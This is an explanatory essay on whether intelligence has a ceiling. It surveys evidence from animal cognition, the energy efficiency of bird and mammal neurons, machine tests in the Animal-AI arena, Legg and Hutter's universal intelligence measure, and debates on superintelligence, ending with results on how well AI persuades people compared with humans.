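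Training in humans fits this pattern fairly well. Reviews of experiments with working-memory exercises, chess and music lessons have found that people get better at what they practise, but gains on unrelated tests are close to zero when the control group also does something engaging. Schooling trains a much wider range of skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement in general intelligence or in many separate skills that IQ tests use.

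Transfer also requires the tasks to share some mechanism that can still improve, and learning is the most obvious candidate. A commenter under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested that the closest thing to a general-intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which isn't clever itself but builds specialised abilities as they are needed. Another pointed out that people can become chemical engineers or programmers, although evolution never selected anyone for either job. This is the most impressive known case of transfer, and it is hard to explain unless the abilities that helped our ancestors survive were already very flexible. But nobody knows which pressures on those ancestors produced the flexibility. Even for carnivores, which are much better studied, Holekamp and Benson-Amram (2017), in *The evolution of intelligence in mammalian carnivores*, consider it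 unclear which environmental challenges favour better cognition.

If transfer is weak, a designer could still try to assemble a general mind from specialists. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives an invented example of what could go wrong. It scores minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get each mind's power. Suppose the first three minds in the table are equally hard to build.

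| Mind | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, combined badly | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| The same two, combined without loss | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

Because the scores are multiplied, any serious weakness greatly lowers the result, yet the social specialist still beats the generalist. Combining it with a spatial specialist produces a system slightly weaker than the social specialist alone if the two interfere, and twenty times as powerful if they don't. The numbers are arbitrary, but the difference between the last two rows illustrates the integration problem that Burden's group found in robots, where combining excellent parts had not produced a good runner.

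## How comparisons across species could test the claim

Humans are a single species, so their intelligence is a single data point. It may have stopped increasing where it did because evolution came close to a limit, or because harmful mutations, difficult births or a lack of benefit held it back. Other animals provide more data. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, and since then crows, parrots, monkeys and apes have all had to find hidden food and keep track of rivals. These lineages should have reached roughly the same level if evolution reliably gets close to the best design for such problems, but some should have got much further than others if it often stops short.

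### What each result would suggest

Suppose researchers gave several lineages a task that matters to all of them, and knew the best possible score.

| Result | Gap to the practical limit for brains made of neurons |
|---|---|
| All lineages score close to the best possible | Small for this task |
| All reach a similar score far below the best possible | Unclear |
| Scores differ widely although the brains weigh and consume about the same | Large, at least for the lineages that do worse |
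| Scores keep rising with the number of neurons, up to the largest brains | Larger brains could probably do better still |

If the species compared all perform at a similar level, far below the best score, the reason is unclear. Neurons may be unable to do better, or doing better may not have helped any animal leave more offspring. Large differences between species are easier to interpret. If a crow did as well as a monkey on a tenth of the energy, the monkey's brain would be using at least ten times the practical minimum for that task. Researchers can also compare parts of the human brain, such as its neurons, with those of other species.

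### Birds pack more neurons into less brain

Crows and parrots do about as well as chimpanzees on many tests, although their brains weigh only 10 to 20 grams and chimpanzee brains weigh about 400 grams, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022). Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues found part of the explanation in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They counted the neurons of 28 bird species, including 11 parrots and 13 songbirds (six of them from the crow family). Parrot and songbird brains had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. In crows and parrots, an unusually large share of the neurons was in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals.

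MRCVSonline's *Parrot and songbird brains 'contain more neurons than primates'* reports that the parrots' brains weighed from 1.15 to 20.73 grams and held between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons. The largest had about 150 million neurons per gram, while a human brain, with 86 billion neurons in roughly 1,400 grams, has about 61 million. At the largest parrot brain's density, a human-sized brain would hold 210 billion neurons. But density falls as brains grow, from almost 200 million neurons per gram in the smallest parrot brain. If it kept falling at the same rate, a parrot brain of human size would hold about 140 billion neurons, or 1.7 times the human number. That estimate is a long extrapolation, because a human brain is almost 70 times as heavy as the largest parrot brain.

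That many neurons could have needed too much energy to run. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* examined six mammals and found that each neuron used nearly the same amount of glucose, which suggested that energy use per neuron is fixed. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) used radioactive sugar and a scanner to measure glucose use in pigeons. In awake birds, 100 grams of brain tissue would use about 27 micromoles of glucose a minute, or 13 milliwatts per gram, close to the human brain's 14. Since pigeon brain tissue contains far more neurons per gram, each one uses only about a third as much energy as the average mammalian neuron. At the pigeon's rate, the 20 watts that run 86 billion human neurons could run about 230 billion.

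von Eugen's group scanned only four awake pigeons and six anaesthetised ones. They didn't count neurons in the same birds, but took the number per gram from the 2016 data, according to Scientific American. Pigeons also aren't the clever birds in question, since a raven has about 17 times as many neurons in its pallium. Onur Güntürkün, who led the research, had expected small neurons to use less energy, but not this much less. He suspects that birds' higher body temperature explains part of the difference and that unknown factors explain the rest.

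If a bird's neuron does as much work as a mammal's, the human brain falls short of the practical limit on energy efficiency by at least a factor of two or three, and perhaps by almost as much on weight. But a bird's smaller neurons may each do less work, for example because they have fewer connections. Behavioural tests are the best check on this. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, eight hand-raised ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orang-utans on a large set of tests. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which birds with more neurons in the pallium were more often seen doing something new, such as trying an unfamiliar food.

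*Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots, like primates, have an enlarged pathway between the forebrain and the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The two lineages converged on a similar layout but have quite different densities of neurons, which counts against the idea that evolution always produces the same best brain.

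### Do some primates do better at everything?

The g factor describes differences between individuals, but one can also ask whether some species do better than others on most tests. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined published experiments on primates that used nine kinds of test. No genus was especially good at only one kind. Some genera did better overall, and the great apes were clearly ahead. A single ranking of the genera agreed with the results in 85% of 229 comparisons between two genera. Because the ranking was fitted to the same results, even random results would agree with it more than half the time, but 85% is still high.

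Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared 62 primate species by their behaviour instead of test scores. They counted published reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception and feeding on hidden foods such as roots. After correcting for how much each species had been studied, they found that all five counts correlated positively with each other. Species that scored high on the factor shared by the five counts also tended to have larger brains and to learn better in captivity. The correction can't remove every bias, since a field worker may be quicker to see deception in an ape than in a lemur.

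They estimate that high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times in primates, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. If so, several primate lineages evolved past the level at which other monkeys stayed, so that level isn't a limit on primate brains.

### Reaching into a transparent tube

Evan MacLean and colleagues ran the largest comparison of single tasks in 2014, testing 567 animals of 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tests. In one, called A-not-B, an animal found food several times in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Absolute brain size predicted success better than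 brain size relative to body size did.

The sample included few birds, and results from more birds soon failed to fit the pattern. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the three members of the crow family did as well as great apes in the cylinder test. The commentary *Bird brains* points out that their high neuron counts could explain this. But parrots, which also have many neurons and are good at waiting for better food, did poorly in the same test, which led to the question in the title *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* gives a partial answer. Cats matched apes and crows with a large cylinder but did worse with smaller ones, so a species' score can depend on how well the apparatus fits its body.

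It is also unclear whether such tests measure the same ability. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, reanalysed five tasks that earlier researchers had treated as tests of inhibition. Scores on A-not-B correlated with willingness to wait for a larger reward, while three tasks that involved cups, screens and swing doors formed a separate group. This grouping is tentative because the data covered just seven species. Dunbar and Shultz also found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on A-not-B, which would mean that MacLean's two tests lead to different conclusions about birds and other mammals.

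### Three cups and a delay

ManyPrimates, a collaboration of research groups, tried to remove differences in method as a source of confusion by giving every species the same memory test. Its pilot study, described in *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*, checked whether different teams could run the test on different species. The full study tested 421 animals from 41 primate species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. Scores didn't correlate with any of eleven features of the species' way of life, such as diet, group size and the distance they travel each day.

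van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, added brain size to the analysis. Across all 41 species, it predicted scores only weakly, and the result just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. When they removed species with few animals, the relationship became steadily stronger, and it was almost perfect in the 11 species with at least ten animals each. Dropping unreliable averages is reasonable, and a cutoff of seven animals also gave a clear result. But 11 species is a small sample, and several are close relatives.

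In those 11 species, the score rose by about 8 percentage points with each doubling of brain mass. By this estimate, a marmoset with an 8-gram brain would choose correctly 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and a chimpanzee with a 370-gram brain would choose correctly 81% of the time.

Brain size made about as much difference with no delay as with a delay of 30 seconds. If larger brains improved memory, the difference should have grown with the delay. Van Schaik's group suspects that large-brained animals were more attentive while the experimenter hid the food. They cite two species of monkey that did much better with nine boxes than with two, apparently because they didn't bother to watch carefully when a guess would often be right. *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test* (Sehner, Mobili and colleagues, 2025) reports that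 marmosets did very well on one kind of memory test but badly on a more traditional one. Marmosets' low score with three cups may therefore be a poor measure of what they can remember.

Van Schaik's reanalysis also casts doubt on a popular measure of animal intelligence, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), because EQ did not predict memory scores in any of the samples. EQ is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for a mammal of its weight. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* suggests it as perhaps the nearest thing to an IQ for animals, with 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans.

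### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail went much further than these objections. He argued that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans, so researchers should assume that a goldfish, a pigeon and a monkey are equally intelligent. He thought humans were the exception because they have language. When a species fails a test, it may have misperceived the material, been unable to make the right movement or not wanted the reward. Macphail asked researchers to rule out such causes before blaming a lack of intelligence.

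This is good advice for any single test. As a general hypothesis, it is very hard to refute, because someone can always suggest another reason for a failure. It also fits badly with the consistent ranking that Deaner and colleagues found, since poor eyesight or lack of appetite would have to hold back the same genera in nearly every kind of test. However, test design could consistently favor apes, because humans design the tests, usually with cups, levers and screens, and apes have hands and eyes much like ours.

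If Macphail were right, vertebrate brains could differ a thousandfold in size without any difference in intelligence, and the addition of language alone would have raised humans far above the rest. The level the other species shared would then be a poor guide to how intelligent a brain can be.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

Even a simple comparison between species is hard, as the best-known case of an animal beating people at a mental task shows. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) showed subjects five numerals at random places on a touchscreen, covered the numerals with white squares, and had the subjects touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for 0.21 seconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right, while university students got about 40%.

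The difference in memory is only about one numeral, which is smaller than those percentages make it look. Someone who remembers where the first three numerals were and guesses the order of the last two is right half the time, and someone who remembers four is always right. Ayumu's score fits an average of about 3.6 remembered numerals, and the students' score fits an average of about 2.7.

Ayumu had also practised much more than the people he was compared with. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people matched his accuracy after extended practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) found that practised students did better than he had. These studies don't show which species has the better memory, because Ayumu was the best of six chimpanzees and nobody has given large groups of both species the same practice from the same age.

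People can also do worse than other animals because of what they have learned. In experiments like those in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility in an optional-switch task*, participants learned to touch two squares in order before touching a triangle. Later, the triangle was available from the start. Monkeys readily took the shortcut, while most people kept following the rule. The monkeys did better on this task, but few would conclude that they are more intelligent than people.

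### A fairer score

These cases suggest several improvements. The tasks should be as varied as in the best studies of individual animals, and the apparatus should fit each species' body. Easy trials with the same reward would show whether an animal is trying. Practice should continue until scores stop rising, so that researchers compare ability rather than experience. The difficulty should also suit the species. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, for example, used a delay of only five seconds because a harder test could have left every lemur guessing.

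The scores also need a common scale. Slate Star Codex imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse has 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, but such numbers have no unit and no upper end. Vision scientists have a better method. They calculate the score of an *ideal observer*, which makes the best possible use of the information given, and express the subject's performance as a share of it:

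(score − chance) / (ideal score − chance).

Suppose one feeder contains food 80% of the time and another 20%, and a crow may open one of them each day. An ideal observer that has learned the odds always opens the better feeder and finds food on 80% of days. Many animals divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards. A crow that opens the better feeder 80% of the time finds food on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of days. Choosing at random would find food on 50% of days, so the crow achieves (68 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 60%, of the possible gain over chance. It would seem to achieve only 36% if the maximum were set at 100%, a score that even the ideal observer can't reach.

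Mattingly's group used the same idea when they compared *E. coli* with an ideal cell. It allows fair comparisons between animals with different senses, as long as the ideal observer gets only the information that reaches the animal's eyes or nose. But it doesn't account for the resources that thinking uses, so a shortfall doesn't prove that a better brain would have been worth having. It also requires calculating the best possible score, which is easy for remembering numerals, but nobody knows how to do this for inventing a tool.

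### How many species are enough

Even with perfect tests, the small number of species would be a problem. When researchers relate scores to brain size or energy use, each species provides only one data point, however many animals they test. With 12 independent species, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows how much adding species helps if the true correlation is 0.5.

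| Independent species | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of finding a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 80% |
| 41 | 0.31 | 92% |

A study of 12 species would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5, and any estimate that reached significance would be too high.

Related species count for less, as in the dispute over Rubisco. If n species fall into groups of m close relatives, they are worth roughly

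n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

independent ones, where a and b are the shares of the variation in the two traits that lies between groups. For 40 species in ten groups of four, with 90% of the variation in both traits between groups, the formula gives 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.81), or about 12. The study would look like the last row of the table but have the power of the first.

Van Schaik's group corrected for ancestry by using a hundred possible versions of the primate family tree. Dunbar and Shultz made no correction because earlier analyses of the same kinds of data had found no effect of ancestry. Researchers could also address the problem by testing pairs of close relatives in which one species has many more neurons than the other, with each pair from a separate branch of the tree. With twelve such pairs, the species with more neurons would have to do better in at least ten for the result to be statistically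 significant. Pairs of crows, parrots, monkeys, whales and perhaps octopuses would provide far more evidence about evolution in general than another forty primates.

### The same tests for machines

All animals think with living cells, a restriction that no choice of species can remove. Researchers can use Animal-AI, a virtual arena released in 2019, to give machines tasks adapted from experiments on animals. A simulated agent searches for food among walls, ramps, transparent barriers and boxes. In a competition that year, developers knew which objects could appear but not the 900 tests themselves, and the winning program passed fewer than half of them.

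Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022) gave some of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten, who played them as a video game, and compared them with 30 programs from the competition. Children and programs were about equally good at simple navigation. The children did much better when they had to go around a barrier or remember that a hidden object still existed. Both groups did badly at using tools. In 2024 another team connected general-purpose language models to the arena. The models could complete some of the tasks but did worse than children. Models have improved a great deal since, so those scores are a poor guide to what machines can do now.

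Because the tests are hidden, a program has to cope with tasks that its developers didn't train it for, so a high score is better evidence of general ability than a robot's sprint record. The virtual arena can also record exactly what information the program received, which makes it easier to calculate an ideal observer's score. Comparing efficiency would also require knowing how much energy each machine used, including during training. A rat in a real maze still has a harder job than a program in a virtual copy, since the rat must also deal with smells, slippery floors and fatigue.

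## What a ceiling on general intelligence means, and whether inefficiency shows it is high

Someone can consistently believe that human brains are near the limit of what brains can do and that machines could go much further. The ceiling on general intelligence depends on which kinds of thinker are included, and people in this debate use "ceiling" to mean at least four different things.

| Thinkers allowed | What sets the ceiling | Where humans stand |
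|---|---|---|
| Brains made of neurons in a human skull | Space, heat, noise and food | Somewhat below it |
| Machines on a given budget | Money, electricity and current technology | Depends on the budget and the task |
| Any physical system | The laws of physics | Far below it in computing speed, unknown in intelligence |
| Any agent in theory | The definition of intelligence | Unknown |

The human brain probably falls short of the best brain that would fit in a skull. Small, energy-efficient neurons like those of birds might roughly double the number that a skull could hold and a body could supply with energy. That could matter a great deal, but it would be far less than a millionfold improvement.

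The ceiling for machines depends more on budget than on size, since they don't have to fit in a skull. At the electricity price Byrnes used, a machine that needs a million times the brain's 20 watts would cost $2,000 an hour to run, which a large company could easily afford. This ceiling rises whenever chips improve or electricity gets cheaper, so any estimate of it should include a date.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) says he thinks no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine can't. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, but even it can't correctly predict, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

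This limit applies equally to people and machines, because a clerk with unlimited paper and time could carry out any program by hand. Minds do differ in how much they can compute before the answer stops being useful, and the physical limits on that amount are very high.

More computing doesn't always achieve much, however. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices. A laptop that tries a billion combinations a second can try every combination of 46 choices in a day. A kilogram of matter working at the physical limit of 5 × 10^50 operations a second since the Big Bang could have done the same for 227 choices. It would have tried more than 10^54 times as many combinations to solve a problem with only about five times as many choices.

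Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses this kind of problem to argue that even exponential growth in computing power won't let machines solve everything. He accepts that programs often find good answers using shortcuts and that the theory mostly describes the worst case, but there are limits to how good the shortcuts can be.

### The best possible agent

The best-known attempt to define intelligence for any agent at all comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. The agent's score is

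Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that gets half the possible reward in the simpler environment therefore adds over 16,000 times as much to its score as a specialist adds by performing perfectly in the more complex one.

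Legg and Hutter compare several agents to illustrate this. One keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation. It outscores Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue can only play chess. But the table-based agent fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it doesn't store its last action.

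An agent with a longer memory can alternate but may do badly on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns more than five times as much as two turns of rest. The agent has to plan two steps ahead to discover this. Memory and planning both raise the score because they help in many environments.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on the simpler rule, so their measure gives higher scores to agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)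 supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these weights, because the environments that matter to people may not be simple.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its experience so far and gives simpler ones more weight. It then works out where every course of action could lead and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

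Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that intelligence has an upper bound on this measure, which at face value would rule out an intelligence explosion. But the bound comes from how the measure is defined. The reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, so the score has a maximum, as an exam marked out of 100 does.

Hutter also shows that whether intelligence has an upper limit depends on the scale used to measure it. If an agent's intelligence score I is between 0 and 1, 1/(1 − I) ranks agents in the same order but has no upper limit. An agent that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 gains only 0.09 on the original scale, but goes from 10 to 100 on the new one. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he thinks a tiny lead on that scale could decide a contest between very intelligent agents, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

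### Why this maximum does not place humans

Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might compare quite well with us.

The score depends on K, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) try to estimate it for computer programs in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they acknowledge that the definition is hard to turn into a practical test.

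The choice of programming language is a worse problem. K is the length of the shortest program on some reference machine, and it varies by machine. Because K is in the exponent, if switching machines makes one environment's description 20 bits shorter and leaves the others unchanged, that environment's weight grows about a millionfold. This can happen even though a switch between reasonable machines changes K by at most a small constant, which is why Legg and Hutter consider the choice nearly harmless.

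Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent following any behaviour a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button, can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is designed to favour it. Such a machine gives most of the weight to a world where any other action means no reward ever again. With a suitable choice of machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. These machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no agreed way to pick a natural one.

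They also prove that every possible way of behaving is Pareto-optimal across all computable environments, because when two agents behave differently, each earns more reward than the other in some environment. This is the extreme case of the light bulb example, where even a badly wound bulb is on the Pareto front once enough measures count.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the more practical point that an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth would do better here than AIXI, which starts with none. For example, Google's self-driving software would drive a car more safely than AIXI, even though it would do much worse than AIXI at everything else.

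Legg and Hutter's measure gives most of the weight to very simple environments, which people may handle almost perfectly, so the human score could be close to the maximum. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that every human would score quite low, because most possible problems are things that people are bad at, such as finding two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. His conclusion would follow if the measure weighted every problem equally.

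A mind could score close to the maximum and still have a lot of room for the improvements people care about. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^-301, so a mind could go from ignorance to mastery in thousands of such environments with no visible change in its score. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the best possible at achieving goals, but he says he can't rule it out.

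### Single tasks have ceilings too

Noughts and crosses is a simple example of a task where extra intelligence soon helps very little. Two careful players always draw, and a child can learn never to lose. A far more intelligent player could do better only by guessing which mistakes a weak opponent will make.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by brute force means following every line of play to the end, which no computer can do. The best programs are still rated roughly 700 points above the best people. By the standard formula, a program with that lead would score about 98% against a human champion, although the two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable. Yet top programs nearly always draw against each other from the normal starting position, so a program with a million times their computing power might gain very little.

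Forecasts can have a ceiling for a different reason. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, a forecast stays useful for

2 × log2(E / e) days,

where e is the error in the initial measurement and E is the largest error that the forecaster can accept. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds 2 × log2(1,000), or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. In real weather the gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

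A limit on forecasting doesn't always limit what an agent can do. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will lean a minute from now, but many people can keep it upright that long by correcting it as it moves. An agent that can act often enough needs only short forecasts.

A limit on how well a task can be done also limits what extra intelligence can achieve on it, but it doesn't show that general intelligence has a low ceiling. Hutter remarks that it is easy to design a game so complex that all the accessible matter in the universe couldn't play it perfectly. There will therefore always be tasks with room for improvement, though it is harder to say whether many of them matter to anyone.

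### Testing the four premises

The case for a high ceiling assumes that evolved designs fall far short of physical limits. Most of the designs that scientists have measured do, though rod cells and the fastest enzymes are exceptions. But engineers may not be able to reach physical limits either, and evolved designs tend to be much closer to practical limits. The best crops are within about a factor of two of their practical limits, and an albatross is within about a factor of ten of an ideal glider. These gaps are large enough to matter, but they don't suggest that intelligence could increase a millionfold.

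The first premise may hold for bodies but not for the brain. Evolution may have optimised sensing and computing better than limbs, because nerve cells have had a very long time to improve and don't need steel or wheels to handle signals well. If so, Cannell's view that the brain is close to its practical limits is at its most plausible.

But the evidence for such a difference is mixed. *E. coli* wastes most of the information that reaches its sensors, despite its huge populations. In Burden's comparison, animals outran robots even though signals travel much more slowly in nerves than in cables. If anything, this suggests that animals' bodies are better designed than their nerves.

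The evidence has a more serious gap. Nearly all the measurements concern energy, speed or size, and nobody has measured how far the brain's methods of learning and reasoning fall short of the best possible ones. The second premise may well be true of the brain's methods, but the known inefficiency of neurons doesn't show that it is.

The inference from inefficiency to greater possible capability is even weaker. Inefficiency shows that a better design could do the same work with fewer resources, but not that it could do anything new. A supercomputer that plays noughts and crosses perfectly wastes almost all its energy, but no other design can play better. An ant's brain, on the other hand, might be extremely efficient and still be unable to learn algebra.

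For the same reason, an efficient brain would not show that the ceiling is low. With a thousand times the energy, a machine no more efficient than the brain could do a year of human thinking in less than nine hours. It could instead run a thousand minds at once, or perhaps one much larger mind.

Walsh doubts that speed would help much, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But extra thinking time would help a person far more than a dog, because a person can learn most subjects given enough time, while a dog could never learn chess.

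Hutter distinguishes between two kinds of speedup. If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes for the agent. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each decision and should decide better, though there may still be a limit to how much it can work out from the information it has. For example, a doctor with a century to think between two blood tests would still have to wait for the second result.

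Returns on better designs and more computing may also diminish. In Walsh's example, a system that first gains half its original ability, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, can improve forever without becoming more than twice as able as it was at the start. Problems may also get harder as research advances. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that scientists need more and more specialised knowledge as they go deeper into a natural system, and he called this the "complexity brake".

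But diminishing returns don't always lead to a ceiling. If successive gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original ability, the total eventually passes any level, though slowly. After a thousand rounds it is only about 7.5 times the original. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and a few disappointing early rounds can't establish that.

Finally, gains may stay confined to single tasks. Hoel bases his version of this objection on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, under which an algorithm that does better than others on some problems must do worse on the rest. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that could be described but not built, one that survives heat better than deep-sea bacteria, reproduces faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas.

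The theorems give equal weight to all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no method can predict the next toss better than guessing. The real world is much more regular, so some methods can do better than others on nearly everything we care about. Hoel knows this and relies on a looser principle, that improving a mind for some tasks makes it worse at others.

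A reader replied to Hoel's essay that humans are better than lizards at solving a huge variety of problems. The reader wrote that there may be a boundary beyond which every gain involves a trade-off, but humans could be a long way from it, just as the speed of light doesn't stop machines from being very fast. This argument seems right. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI as general as humans in his lifetime, though he still considers a true superintelligence impossible.

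The reply removes a reason to think broad improvement is impossible, but doesn't show that it is easy. Tryon's rats, for example, got better at one maze without becoming better learners in general.

### How much room is there above humans?

Walsh's argument from limits is more modest than his title suggests. He says that physical laws constrain every thinking machine and that complex systems may have limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number, which relates the size of primate groups to the size of their brains and puts the human limit at 100 to 250 stable relationships. He suggests that intelligence might have a similar limit, but he sees no reason to think that humans are close to it or that it must be far above our level.

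In 2016 Walsh expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. But he doubted there would be runaway growth, partly because being good at a task isn't the same as being good at improving oneself. His argument is therefore mainly about the speed of progress and is compatible with a very high ceiling.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that humans may be close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation. Evolution raised intelligence gradually, and the first species to reach that minimum began to build on its own discoveries. Technology then developed so fast that selection had little time to raise intelligence further.

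The timing partly supports him. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, which is too recent for a mutation with a 1% advantage to have spread through a large population, so biological evolution has changed us little since then. But humans existed long before they farmed, and something other than a lack of intelligence, such as climate or small populations, may have delayed them. They may have crossed Bostrom's threshold much earlier, and selection would then have had time to take them further above it.

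Even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, they could also be near the maximum for a brain, though it would be quite a coincidence for the two levels to be so close. Hutter knows of no good argument that humans are close to the top even among possible biological minds, and thinks it less likely still that they are close to the top among all possible minds.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this way of comparing minds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for judging people and machines by their power to change their surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare machines with people who use AI.

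Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will greatly outperform trained humans at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In his slides, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: limited computing power, as in chess; limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing; and lack of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

They say that many areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The trained people may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

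Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely. They also compare AI with humans who use AI, which makes it hard for any machine to do better. Someone who copies every move from a chess program plays as well as the program does. If that counts as human ability with the help of AI, humans will never fall far behind AI in chess, regardless of how well they play on their own.

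### Persuasion, forecasting and mathematics

The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and about 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved them.

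| Persuaders | Change in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Nobody in these two rounds had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

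In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

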